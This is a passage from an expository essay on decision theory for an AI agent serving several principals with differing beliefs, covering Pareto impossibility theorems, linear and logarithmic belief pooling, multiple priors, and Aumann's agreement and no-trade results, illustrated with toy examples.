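A natural fix is to use Alice's beliefs for decisions that affect only Alice, and to pool beliefs for the rest. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler lend this some support. They think averaging both utilities and probabilities is natural when a country decides whether to use nuclear power or go to war, because someone has to make that decision for the whole group. They consider the averages "not very relevant" to decisions that people can make separately.

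They also offer a workable definition of who has a stake. A person is involved in a choice between two options if there is at least one state in which they care which option the agent picks. This depends only on people's utilities, so Bob can't become involved in Alice's treatment just by having an opinion about it. Under this rule, the agent uses Alice's 90% and provides the treatment. Alice and Bob are both involved in dividing the cake, so the agent pools their beliefs and cuts the cake in half.

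One difficulty is that a very small stake can reverse the result. If the treatment takes up some of the robot's time and lowers Bob's utility by 0.01, he becomes involved. The agent then has to pool his beliefs with Alice's, and its estimate of what the treatment is worth to Alice falls from 3 to −1. Shared agents often have limited time and money, so few of their decisions involve only one person. A partner or parent who cares about Alice's health would be involved in all her treatments.

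A more serious problem is that the rule can give the agent circular preferences. Suppose a dealer sells two tickets that each cost 6 and pay 10, measured in utility. Alice's ticket pays if the cake is red, and Bob's pays if it is green. Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of winning, so each expects to gain 3. Each purchase involves only one person, so the agent buys Bob's ticket and then Alice's. Together the tickets cost 12 and always pay 10, so Alice and Bob lose a total of 2 to the dealer.

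If the agent now compares having both tickets with having neither, the choice involves both people, so it pools their beliefs and, with equal utility weights, prefers having neither. It therefore prefers Bob's ticket to no tickets, both tickets to Bob's ticket, and no tickets to both. A dealer who offered refunds could take it through this cycle repeatedly and charge a small fee at each step. Designers could prevent this by deciding in advance which decisions are private and never letting the agent reconsider them together. The agent would then buy both tickets and keep them, as Alice and Bob would have done on their own.

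Pooling can also do better than each person's own beliefs in some private decisions. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who know the average risk of an accident but believe that accidents happen to other people. Suppose ten drivers all know that exactly one of them will crash, and each gives themselves a 1% chance and each of the others 11%. The nuisance of wearing a seat belt lowers a driver's utility by 1, and the belt's protection in a crash raises it by 20. Each driver expects a benefit of only 0.2 from that protection, so an agent that deferred to each of them would leave them all unbelted. A linear pool with equal weights gives every driver a 10% chance of crashing, which raises the expected benefit to 2 and makes the belt worth wearing. The pooled probability is better here because the drivers' estimates of their own risk can't all be right, given the average risk they all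 accept.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler mention a proposal by Gayer that counts a change as an improvement only if everyone expects each person to gain. This test uses the same cross-terms as the pooled agent, but requires each one to be favourable separately. Alice's treatment also fails this test, because Bob expects her to lose 5.

### Bets outside the agent

The pooled agent could also leave its principals free to bet with each other. Critch and Russell note that principals usually continue to exist in their agents' environments, but leave the consequences for future work. In the cake case, Alice and Bob can undo the robot's decision. Before the cake arrives, they sign a contract under which Bob gives Alice his half if the cake is red and Alice gives Bob hers if it is green. The robot cuts the cake in half, and the winner collects the loser's half. Alice and Bob each expect 27 again,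 and the final division is the one that the pooled agent rejected.

A market can do the same for goods that people can divide more finely. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) consider two people with logarithmic utility, one of whom gives the first of two states a probability of 60% while the other gives it 40%. Suppose an agent gives each of them half of a good in both states, and they can trade claims on each state. The first person then ends up with 60% of the good in the first state and 40% in the second, and the other person gets the rest. An own-beliefs agent with equal starting weights would have divided the good in the same way. This isn't specific to logarithmic utility, because trade in claims on every state follows the same likelihood-ratio rule that Beker and Espino describe for a planner.

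A pooled agent with equal utility weights would regret this trade in either state, since ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 is less than 2 ln 0.5. However, Blume and colleagues calculate that the even split is better for both people only if the first state's true probability is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, one of them benefits from the trade, on average, at the other's expense.

Outside bets may be smaller than the ones an own-beliefs agent would make. In a one-period example in *Diverse Beliefs* (2010), a study of markets whose traders disagree, each trader gains by acting as if their beliefs were closer to the average than they are. People can also stake only what they can hand over, so Alice can bet her cake with Bob but not her health.

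The agent can sometimes undo a bet. If the robot knows that Bob owes Alice half a cake whenever the cake is red, it can give Bob all of a red cake, so that each has half after Bob hands over Alice's share. Alice and Bob can avoid this by promising to hand over whatever cake they receive, by betting money, or by keeping the contract secret. To be sure of preventing the bet, the agent would need some control over what its principals do with their own property.

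Dávila (2020), in *Optimal Financial Transaction Taxes*, works out how a government would exercise that control. If investors' differences in belief are unrelated to their other reasons for trading, a planner who judges welfare by any single belief will want to tax trade. When the supply of assets is fixed and the planner doesn't want to redistribute wealth, the best tax is the same whichever belief the planner uses, much as the pooled prior made no difference to the cake. If people trade only because their beliefs differ, the best tax is infinite and stops all trade. In most markets, people also trade to share risks, and the planner wants to preserve that trade. In Dávila's calibration, where 30% of trading volume doesn't serve to share risk, the best tax is only 0.37%.

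A household robot can't impose taxes, so it might lose some of its ability to divide things fairly. Mariotti, Attar and Salanié find in *The Social Costs of Side Trading* that a planner who can't prevent private deals between consumers and firms cannot redistribute at all between different types of consumers. Their result depends on private information, not differing beliefs, so it is only an analogy here.

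Alice and Bob at least choose whether to make outside bets, whereas the own-beliefs agent builds bets into its policy without being asked. But even if outside bets are allowed, the agent still refuses the treatment. A side payment between Alice and Bob doesn't change the sum of their utilities if they value money equally and have equal utility weights, so the agent still assigns the treatment a negative value. Alice can have it only if she can get it without the agent. Allowing outside bets therefore brings back the gambles that pooling was supposed to prevent, but doesn't change the agent's decision on the treatment, which it had much less reason to refuse.

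## What the theorems allow when beliefs and utilities are both combined

The pooled agent refuses Alice's treatment even when both she and Bob want it, and a different pooling rule wouldn't solve the general problem. If the principals' beliefs and utilities both differ enough, an agent with a single prior and a single utility function can satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle only by adopting one principal's beliefs and giving no weight to the utility of anyone whose beliefs differ.

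Choices that affect only one person show why. Suppose the agent does obey the principle. Nobody disagrees about the odds of a fair coin, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to choices with stated odds, and the agent's utility is a weighted sum v₁U₁ + v₂U₂. The agent must choose between two presents for Alice, neither of which matters to Bob. One is a ticket worth 10 to her if the cake is red and nothing otherwise. The other is worth 8 to her whatever the colour. Alice is 90% sure of red, so she values the ticket at 9 and prefers it. If the agent gives red a probability of p, it values the ticket at 10p × v₁ and the safe present at 8 × v₁. When v₁ is positive, it therefore agrees with Alice only if p is above 0.8.

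Alice prefers the ticket to a safe present worth 8.9 but not to one worth 9.1. The agent agrees with her about every choice between the ticket and a safe present only if p is exactly 0.9. The same argument with presents for Bob, who is 90% sure of green, requires p to be 0.1. Since p can't be both, v₁ or v₂ must be zero.

Nakamura shows that this argument needs only two limited parts of the Pareto principle. The agent must respect unanimous preferences between outcomes that are certain, and it must defer to each person about choices that matter only to them, such as the colour of their shirts. Economists call the second part liberalism. Kurata and Nakamura, like much of the literature, trace the impossibility to spurious unanimity, but the example of the presents involves no opposed wishes that could offset opposed beliefs. The impossibility arises there simply because an agent with one prior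 tries to let Alice and Bob each decide their own affairs.

### The impossibility theorems

Mongin (1995) proved the result in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* for any number of people with the kind of preferences the statistician Leonard Savage described, where a person's choices reflect both probabilities and utilities. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, he restates it in a simpler setting and imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new policy. The insurer doesn't know how to ask for probabilities, so the experts only rank the possible versions of the policy. The insurer wants a ranking that respects the experts' unanimous preferences and could be that of someone with beliefs and utilities.

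Suppose two people's probabilities differ, and their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposed, whatever units are used. If the agent only has to share the preferences that both people hold, it must copy one person's beliefs and utilities completely. If it must also side with either person whenever the other is indifferent, no such agent exists, because an agent that copied Alice would be indifferent to which present Bob got. *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012; first published in 1989) also treats the two-person case.

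With more people, Mongin's theorem implies that the agent must take its probabilities from one person if nobody's utility function is a combination of the others', and its utilities from one person if nobody's probabilities are a combination of the others'. When both conditions hold, the agent must take its probabilities and utilities from the same person.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, its values depend only on its members' values, and it adopts any belief that all the members share. They prove that if such a procedure also guarantees Pareto optimality, the group's beliefs must always be those of one member. The linear and logarithmic pools both meet the first three conditions when the utility weights are fixed,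 so neither can guarantee Pareto optimality unless one principal has all the belief weight.

There are exceptions. The impossibility doesn't arise if everyone has the same beliefs or the same utility function. Mongin notes that other solutions may exist when one person's utility is a combination of the others'. For example, suppose that Alice and Bob each put red at 40%, Carol puts it at 70%, and Carol's utility is the average of Alice's and Bob's. With equal utility weights, the own-beliefs agent's objective for what happens if the cake is red is

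0.4U₁ + 0.4U₂ + 0.7 × (U₁ + U₂)/2 = 0.75(U₁ + U₂).

For green it is 0.6U₁ + 0.6U₂ + 0.3 × (U₁ + U₂)/2, which is also 0.75(U₁ + U₂). The agent therefore acts as if it gave red 50%, the equal-weight average of the three opinions, and valued Alice and Bob equally. It obeys the full Pareto principle while using a probability that none of the three holds. But if Carol cares even slightly about something that doesn't matter to the other two, the impossibility result applies again.

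### How the own-beliefs agent escapes

The own-beliefs agent always obeys the Pareto principle without contradicting the theorems, because it doesn't have a single fixed utility function. With equal starting weights, it values outcomes by 0.9U₁ + 0.1U₂ if the cake is red and by 0.1U₁ + 0.9U₂ if it is green. Economists call such a utility function state-dependent, and Mongin shows that the paradox disappears if the group is allowed to have one.

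However, we can then no longer infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. We can describe this agent as giving red 50% and favouring Alice when the cake is red, or as giving red 80%, if we scale down its utilities in the red state and scale up its utilities in the green state to compensate. All such descriptions predict the same choices. Mongin concludes that avoiding the paradox this way also means losing Bayesianism.

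Some economists have tried to restore definite beliefs while still letting utilities depend on the state. Mongin uses a method from Karni, Schmeidler and Vind that considers both a person's actual choices and the choices they would make if they held different, stipulated probabilities. The hypothetical choices reveal the person's utility in each state, and the actual choices then reveal their actual probabilities. If the group must respect unanimity in both sets of choices, the impossibility returns, but only for states in which people's utilities are diverse enough. Mongin gives the example of two holidaymakers, one who likes rock climbing and one who prefers a quiet picnic or a swim. Neither cares what they do in bad weather, so the theorem doesn't restrict how the group distinguishes one kind of bad weather from another. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish,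 Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) likewise find that when two people's state-dependent utilities are identifiable, they can compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

### Applying Pareto only where people agree on the odds

Gilboa and colleagues keep the single prior and the fixed utility function but weaken the Pareto principle. They call an option a lottery if all the principals agree on the probability of each of its outcomes. Under their restricted Pareto condition, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the agent must be indifferent too. A bet on a fair coin is a lottery in this sense. The duel isn't, and neither is Alice's treatment, because she and Bob disagree about whether it will work. The agent can refuse both without violating the condition.

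They prove that an agent that maximizes expected utility meets this condition if and only if its utility function is a linear combination of the principals' utilities and its prior is a linear combination of their probabilities. The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition covers only options whose odds the principals agree on, yet it restricts what the agent may believe about everything else.

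The proof begins with an event that every principal gives a probability of one half. Take two outcomes x and y, where the agent prefers x. One option yields x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another yields the reverse. Every principal is indifferent between the two options, whatever they think of x and y. Both options are lotteries, so the agent must also be indifferent, which is possible only if it too gives the event a probability of one half.

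Suppose each principal considers two events, E and F, equally likely. Alice gives both of them 60% and Bob gives both of them 10%, but the agent gives E 40% and F 30%. Gilboa and colleagues assume that events can be divided as finely as one likes, as with the resting position of a spinning pointer. Some event therefore has a probability, for each principal and for the agent, of half that of E plus half that of "not F". For Alice this is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.5, and for Bob it is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, so the agent must also give it 0.5. But the agent's figures add up to 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55.

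To avoid this contradiction, the agent must give E and F the same probability. Its probability for any event can therefore depend only on the principals' probabilities for that event. The usual argument for the linear pool assumes this property, called eventwise independence, but here it follows from a condition on preferences. The same divisibility then forces the dependence to be linear.

The belief coefficients must sum to one, but the theorem doesn't require them to be positive. If Alice gives red 60% and Bob gives it 40%, coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5 yield 70%, so the agent is more confident than either of them, and would become even more confident if Bob became less so. Wide disagreements limit how negative a coefficient can be. With the original 90% and 10%, the same coefficients would yield an impossible 130%. A negative coefficient on someone's utility is worse, since the agent would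 work against one of its principals. The theorem also permits coefficients of zero, so it doesn't exclude dictatorship. Gilboa and colleagues point to further conditions from Harsanyi and Mongin that make the coefficients non-negative or strictly positive. For utilities, it is enough to require the agent to share unanimous preferences between lotteries as well as unanimous indifference.

### Adding Bayesian updating

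People can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives an example in which everyone strongly believes that Brexit harms the British economy. Some believe it because they think that the government's advisers said so and were right. Others believe it because they think that the advisers denied it and were wrong. Restricted Pareto treats this as agreement about the odds, although the beliefs behind it contradict each other. (Private evidence can cause a related problem, which the next section takes up.)

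Dietrich therefore weakens the Pareto condition again, to Minimal Pareto, which applies only if all the principals assign the same probability to every event. Dietrich also adds two conditions on how the group's preferences change when the principals' preferences change. The first, Dynamic Rationality, requires the group to update its preferences by Bayes' rule when all the principals learn that some event has happened. It is the counterpart of external Bayesianity for preferences. The second, continuity, requires that a slight change in the principals' preferences not make the group's preferences jump.

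When there are at least three states and the principals' utilities are held fixed, the only rules that meet all three conditions are those that combine utilities linearly and beliefs by a logarithmic pool. Dietrich calls these linear-geometric rules. The corresponding rules in Gilboa and colleagues' theorem are linear-linear, meaning that they combine both utilities and beliefs linearly.

The argument about beliefs starts from the fact that updating preserves odds. If everyone learns that the cake is red or green, each person's odds of red against green stay the same, and so must the group's. After this news, people's beliefs consist of nothing except those odds, so the group's odds can depend only on the principals' odds. Write f(a, b) for the group's odds when Alice's are a and Bob's are b. (A separate step shows that the same f works for every pair of colours.) For any of them, the odds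 of red against white equal the odds of red against green times the odds of green against white. So f must satisfy

f(aa′, bb′) = f(a, b) × f(a′, b′).

The only continuous functions that do this have the form a^w₁ × b^w₂. If Alice and Bob have the same probabilities, the group must have them too, so the exponents must sum to one. Continuity also rules out negative exponents, because they would make the group almost certain of a state as one person's probability for it approached zero.

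Going from two colours to three adds a third state. With only two states, any informative news leaves just one possible, so there are no odds left to preserve. Dynamic Rationality then imposes almost no constraint, and the linear pool also qualifies.

For utilities, the proof uses the fact that news changes what people believe but not what they want, so the group's utility function must stay the same after any update. Dietrich shows that a chain of updates, some of them run backwards, connects any set of beliefs to any other, so the group's utility function can't depend on beliefs. It must therefore be the same as when everybody shares the same beliefs, where Minimal Pareto and Harsanyi's theorem make it a weighted sum of individual utilities.

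### The duel after the news

Dietrich illustrates the conflict with a new version of the duel that has three possible states. In the first, gentleman 1 is stronger and would win, while in the second, gentleman 2 is stronger and would win. In the third, they are equally strong, but gentleman 2 would win because he has a superior weapon. Both men then learn that gentleman 2 has no such weapon. Not fighting is worth 0 to each of them. Gentleman 1 is afraid of dying, but gentleman 2 is reckless and is indifferent between losing and not fighting.

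The table gives each man's utilities, his probabilities for the three states in order, and the expected utility of the duel. The groups weight the men equally.

| | Utility if 1 wins | Utility if 2 wins | Probabilities before | Duel before | Probabilities after | Duel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
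| Linear group, pooling again | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
| Linear group, using Bayes' rule | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 0.08 |
| Linear-geometric group | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

Both men want to fight before and after the news, but every version of the group refuses before it. After the news, a group that averages the men's new probabilities puts gentleman 1's chance of winning at 72%. It values the duel at −0.19 (0.72 × 0.5 − 0.28 × 2, using unrounded probabilities) and still refuses. If it had instead updated its own earlier probabilities, it would have put his chance at 0.50/0.60 = 83%, valued the duel at 0.08, and approved it. The linear-geometric group values the duel at 0.01 whether it pools the men's new probabilities or updates its own earlier ones.

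The group that pools again after the news abandons the plan it made beforehand. Before the news, the plan "fight only if gentleman 2 has no superior weapon" is worth 0.50 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.05 by the group's probabilities. That is better than never fighting, so the group adopts the plan. When it learns that there is no such weapon, it averages the men's new opinions and decides not to fight.

An agent that pools its principals' beliefs once and then only updates is in the table's fourth row. It would carry out the plan, so Dietrich's theorem gives it no reason to switch to a logarithmic pool. A company would have good reason to use a logarithmic pool if it periodically asked its principals for their latest views and rebuilt the agent's prior from them.

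The theorem also holds for news that reaches only one principal, as long as every principal's beliefs have positive weight. If gentleman 1 alone learns that there is no superior weapon, his probability for the third state falls to zero, and so does the group's. Letting one person rule out a state for the group is appropriate if people give a state zero probability only when they have conclusive evidence against it.

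Dietrich's rule violates restricted Pareto. In the earlier case, Alice and Bob both give white a 10% chance but make opposite guesses about which other colour the cake is likely to be. A ticket that pays if the cake is white is a lottery by Gilboa and colleagues' definition, so restricted Pareto requires the agent to use 10%, but the logarithmic pool gives white 35%. Dietrich conjectures that any rule satisfying both sets of requirements must copy one person's beliefs.

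The Brexit example is a good reason not to trust every agreement about odds, but the cake example seems different. Although Alice and Bob expect different colours, neither's belief that white is unlikely depends on the other being wrong about anything. Minimal Pareto covers neither kind of agreement, because it applies only when the principals disagree about nothing, which is almost never the case for a shared agent.

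### Equal weights and exchanged beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues' theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, so it allows the coefficients to change abruptly when a principal changes their mind slightly. Dietrich's conditions prevent this, since the weights in a linear-geometric rule may depend on the principals' utilities but not on their beliefs. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) also looks for a rule that works for all possible preferences, but arrives at a linear pool. The rule averages the principals' beliefs with equal weight, rescales each principal's utility function to run from 0 to 1, and adds the utilities.

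Brandl's main new axiom is restricted monotonicity. Suppose Bob is initially indifferent to everything and the agent is indifferent between options f and g. If Bob then acquires preferences and prefers f to g, the agent must now prefer f too, provided that Bob's new beliefs and the agent's old ones assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of each option.

An example shows why Brandl includes the proviso. Option f leads to outcome a if the cake is red and to outcome b if it is green, while option g leads to c for certain. Alice is 90% sure of red and values a, b and c at 1, 0 and 0.9, so she is indifferent between f and g. Bob is 90% sure of green and values them at 0, 1 and 0.8, so he prefers f, which he expects to yield 0.9. Alice values f because she expects a, and Bob because he expects b. If they shared any probability of red between 20% and 90%, both would prefer g, even though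 adding Bob's preference to Alice's indifference seems to favour f.

Restricted monotonicity, together with the requirement that the agent be indifferent to everything if all its principals are, implies Gilboa and colleagues' restricted Pareto condition. This is why Brandl's pool is linear, whereas Dietrich's is logarithmic. Another axiom makes the agent trade off the principals' expected utilities in the same way whatever beliefs and tastes produced them. A third treats all principals alike, which makes their weights equal.

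Brandl's average includes only people who care about at least one choice the agent could make. If a robot did nothing except decide on Alice's treatment, the average would exclude Bob and the robot would use her 90%. If the same robot also cut cakes, Bob would count in full, and the robot's estimate of the chance that the treatment works would fall to 50%. This rule is close to the proposal to pool only shared stakes, but it applies to the agent's whole job at once, so it avoids the circular preferences that arise when an agent changes its prior from one choice to the next.

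Kurata and Nakamura describe another weakening of the Pareto principle, from Billot and Qu (2021), in which people imagine exchanging beliefs. The agent must prefer f to g if every principal, keeping their own utilities, would prefer f under every principal's beliefs, including their own. With two principals, this makes four comparisons. This condition is essentially Gayer's test, which Alice's treatment failed. The duel and the winner-takes-all policy fail it too, so the agent can still refuse all three.

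Any linear pooled agent without negative weights satisfies this condition, because its objective is a weighted sum of those expectations, and if they all favour f, so does the sum. Conversely, if there are at least two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, an agent with a single prior that satisfies the condition must use a linear pool with no negative weights. This is the conclusion that Gilboa and colleagues needed extra conditions to reach. The condition also gives the agent more guidance than a rule about uncontroversial odds, because it covers cases where people disagree about the odds but not by enough to affect the choice.

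### Principals who hold a range of probabilities

All of these theorems assume that each principal has exact probabilities. Many people would say only that the chance of red is somewhere between 40% and 90%. The economist Truman Bewley models such a person as having a set of priors. The person judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior. If each option has the higher expected utility under some prior, the person does not rank them.

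Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, study the case where the principals and the group all have sets of priors. Suppose that the group must share any preference that every member holds under all of their own priors, and that each member cares about some outcomes that matter to no one else. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its set of priors must lie within the set of every member who has positive weight. If Alice's range for red is 40% to 90% and Bob's is 10% to 60%, the agent can give both of them positive weight and use any range, or any single figure, between 40% and 60%. If Alice's range is 60% to 90% and Bob's is 10% to 40%, the ranges don't overlap, and the agent must leave one of them out.

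The example with the presents also shows why this result holds. Whenever a ticket for Alice is better than a safe present under every prior in her set, the agent must also prefer the ticket, so it can't hold a prior under which the ticket is worse. The agent's priors must therefore lie in Alice's set, and by the same argument with presents for Bob, they must also lie in his.

This makes the impossibility less severe, since the principals need only one prior in common. But Danan and colleagues find that ranges of belief also create a new kind of dubious agreement. In their example, a country can build a costly defence against warming seas. The defence reduces the normal catch if the temperature rises by less than 3 degrees, but saves the fishery if it rises by more. The technology sector wants to build it because it would be paid to. The fishery sector isn't sure whether the rise will be 2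 degrees or 4, and judges each option by its worst case, so it wants the defence as insurance. The two sectors agree, and their beliefs are identical. Yet if a neighbouring country promised to open its waters to the fishermen after a large rise, the fishery sector would no longer want the defence.

Danan and colleagues call this spurious hedging. They avoid it by applying the Pareto principle only to preferences that hold under all of a person's priors, which excludes the fishery sector's preference. To handle principals whose sets of priors don't overlap, they restrict the principle further, to choices between options whose outcomes everyone values in the same way. Gilboa and colleagues' condition requires common beliefs instead. Under Danan and colleagues' condition, the agent may use any mixture of priors from the principals' sets, so with ranges of 60% to 90% and 10% to 40%, the agent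 may hold any range between 10% and 90%. If each principal has only one prior, the result is again a linear pool without negative weights.

Nakamura shows how fragile the overlap is. Most people who accept a range of probabilities don't find every figure in it equally plausible. Nakamura represents this with a function c(p), which is zero for a person's most plausible priors and larger for less plausible ones. The person judges f at least as good as g if, for every prior p,

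E_p[U(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[U(g)].

An implausible prior can therefore block a preference only if it counts heavily against f. If the agent has such preferences and obeys the full Pareto principle, its function c₀ must satisfy c₀(p) ≥ vᵢcᵢ(p) for every principal i and every p.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob both allow any probability of red, but she finds 51% most plausible and he finds 50% most plausible, with c₁(p) = (p − 0.51)² and c₂(p) = (p − 0.50)². If both have positive weight, c₀ must be above zero everywhere, since no value of p makes both functions zero. But c₀ must be zero somewhere, because the agent must find some prior most plausible. So the agent has to give Alice or Bob zero weight over a difference of one percentage point. In Bewley's model, where people only sort priors into plausible and implausible, Alice and Bob would have identical sets of plausible priors, and this conflict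 would not arise.

The preferences in Nakamura's model can be intransitive, which is awkward. Someone might judge f at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, without judging f at least as good as h. Nakamura finds that requiring the agent to be transitive even if its principals aren't doesn't help, because the agent can still use only priors that everyone with positive weight finds most plausible.

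### Respecting what people decline to judge

Kurata and Nakamura add that the standard Pareto principle doesn't account for people who withhold judgement. They propose a companion principle, under which the agent shouldn't judge f at least as good as g if no principal does. This leads to an impossibility even among people with identical sets of priors, although it seems as modest as the original principle.

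In the example of the two politicians with opposed interests, the reform is worth 30 to the first and −70 to the second in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. Both now think that the probability of the first state is somewhere between 20% and 80%. The reform has an expected value of 10 for the first politician if that probability is 80%, and for the second if it is 20%. Neither can rule out the probability that favours them, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. The new principle then requires that the agent not judge it at least as good either. But with equal utility weights, the reform yields a total of −40 in both states, so the status quo is better under every possible prior.

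Kurata and Nakamura prove that this happens whatever the weights. If utilities are diverse enough, the agent can satisfy the principle only by counting a single person, or only people who share one exact prior. They then restrict the principle, as Danan and colleagues did, to choices where everyone has the same tastes. The agent's set of priors must then be large enough that, however one picks a prior from each principal's set, it contains some average of those priors.

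Suppose the reform is now worth 30 to both politicians in the first state and −70 to both in the second, so it is worthwhile if the first state is at least 70% likely. One politician's range for that probability is 60% to 80%, and the other's is 20% to 30%. Neither of them judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. An agent whose only prior was 80% would approve it, even though that figure comes from one of its principals. To avoid cases like this, for every way of picking one figure from each politician's range, the agent needs at least one prior that lies between the two figures.

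A pooled agent with just one prior can meet this condition, since any figure from 30% to 60% lies between every such pair. But if both politicians' ranges were 20% to 80%, no single figure would meet it, because both might pick 20% or both might pick 80%, and the agent would need to include each. So a single prior can fairly summarize two people who clearly disagree, but not two people who share the same uncertainty. For the second pair, the agent needs the whole range from 20% to 80% and a further rule for choosing when its priors favor different options, such as judging each option by its worst case.

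## The assumption that everyone starts from the same prior

Alice may be 90% sure that the cake is red because she noticed red icing in the kitchen, and Bob 90% sure that it is green because he found a receipt for green food colouring. If they started from the same prior and updated correctly, their disagreement will disappear once they tell each other everything. But they could also hold these beliefs after seeing exactly the same things, if they started from different priors, and then sharing evidence won't help. The linear and logarithmic pools treat the two cases alike, because they use only the probabilities that Alice and Bob end up with.

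Economists and game theorists usually assume a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same probability distribution and reaches their current beliefs by updating it on their own evidence. Many call this the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist who proved the theorem about weighted sums of utilities. Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, describes Harsanyi's view that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs, since people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing.

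### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have completely different evidence and never reveal it.

In an example adapted from Aumann, a robot will open one of four boxes, each equally likely. Boxes 1 and 4 hold red cakes, and boxes 2 and 3 hold green ones. Alice learns only whether the box's number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of information the other gets. If the robot has picked box 1, Alice gives red a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3.

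Alice and Bob also know each other's probabilities. Bob knows that Alice's would be 1/2 whatever she had learned. Alice has ruled out box 4, so she knows that Bob's is 1/3. Both therefore know that they disagree, and knowing this doesn't change either probability. But their disagreement isn't common knowledge. Bob can't rule out box 3, and if it were box 3, Alice would think box 4 was possible and wouldn't know whether Bob's probability was 1/3 or 1.

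Suppose they now talk. Bob announces 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the answer isn't box 4. Alice replies that she is still at 1/2. If the answer were box 3, she would now know that and have dropped to zero, so Bob infers that it is box 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well. They now agree, without having mentioned any evidence. Aumann's result implies that such an exchange continues until the two probabilities are equal.

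The proof starts with the smallest set of boxes that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the right one. If Alice's probability is common knowledge, she must give red the same probability, q₁, whatever she might have learned within that set. The prior probability of red within the set is the average over everything she might have learned, so it is also q₁. The same argument for Bob gives q₂. There is only one prior, so q₁ and q₂ are equal. Before the conversation, the set contains all four boxes, and red has a probability of 1/2. Bob's probability is 1/3 for three of the boxes and 1 for the fourth. It averages to 1/2 over the four boxes, but it can't be common knowledge because it varies.

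In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain the intuition that someone's opinion alone is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

### Bets between people with a common prior

The same reasoning discourages bets. Suppose Alice can buy a ticket from Bob for 5 that pays 12 if the cake is red. She gives red a probability of 1/2, so the ticket is worth 6 to her. He gives it 1/3, so the ticket is worth 4 to him, and each seems to gain 1 from the sale. But Bob can learn from Alice's willingness to buy. If she knew that the box was 3 or 4, she would realize that Bob would sell only if it was box 3, where the ticket is worthless, and she would refuse. Bob can therefore infer that the box is 1 or 2, which makes the ticket worth 6 to him as well, so he keeps it.

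Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general no-trade theorem in 1982. For a simple bet, the result follows from the averaging argument in Aumann's proof. If it were common knowledge that Alice and Bob both expected to gain, each would have to gain on average under their common prior, which is impossible because one person's gain is the other's loss.

A common prior would remove most of the problem of serving principals who disagree. If Alice and Bob had the same prior and shared their evidence, they would have the same probabilities, so the own-beliefs agent and the pooled agent would make the same decisions.

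Conversely, people without a common prior can always find a bet that they all welcome. The simplest case is two people with different distributions and no private evidence, who therefore can't learn anything from each other's willingness to bet. Their distributions must give different probabilities to some event, so both expect to gain if one sells the other a ticket on it at a price in between, like Alice and Bob's $50 ticket on a red cake.

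*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short proof that also covers private evidence. For any finite number of states, a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet for which it is always common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. Samet credits the result to Stephen Morris and, independently, to Yossi Feinberg.

The proof starts with what each person would believe after each piece of information they might receive. Alice's possible priors are all the weighted averages of those beliefs, and so are Bob's. A common prior is a distribution that belongs to both sets. If the sets don't overlap, a flat surface separates them, and its coefficients serve as the payoffs of a bet. The bet has a positive expected value under every prior in Alice's set and a negative one under every prior in Bob's, so Bob is willing to take the other side.

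In the example of the four boxes, Alice's possible priors make boxes 1 and 2 equally likely, and also boxes 3 and 4. Bob's make boxes 1, 2 and 3 equally likely. The only distribution that does both gives each box a probability of 1/4. Now suppose that when Bob learns it isn't box 4, he gives box 1 a probability of 1/2 and boxes 2 and 3 a probability of 1/4 each. A common prior would have to make box 1 both as likely as box 2 and twice as likely, so both would need a probability of zero. Box 3 would then have to be zero to match Bob's beliefs, and box 4 to match Alice's. Probabilities must sum to 1, so there is no common prior. The following bet exploits this.

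| Box | Alice receives | Bob receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | −6 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |

Alice expects to gain 0.5 whether the number is low or high. Bob expects to gain 1 if it is box 4 and 0.5 otherwise. Since both want the bet whatever they learn, neither has reason to become suspicious when the other accepts.

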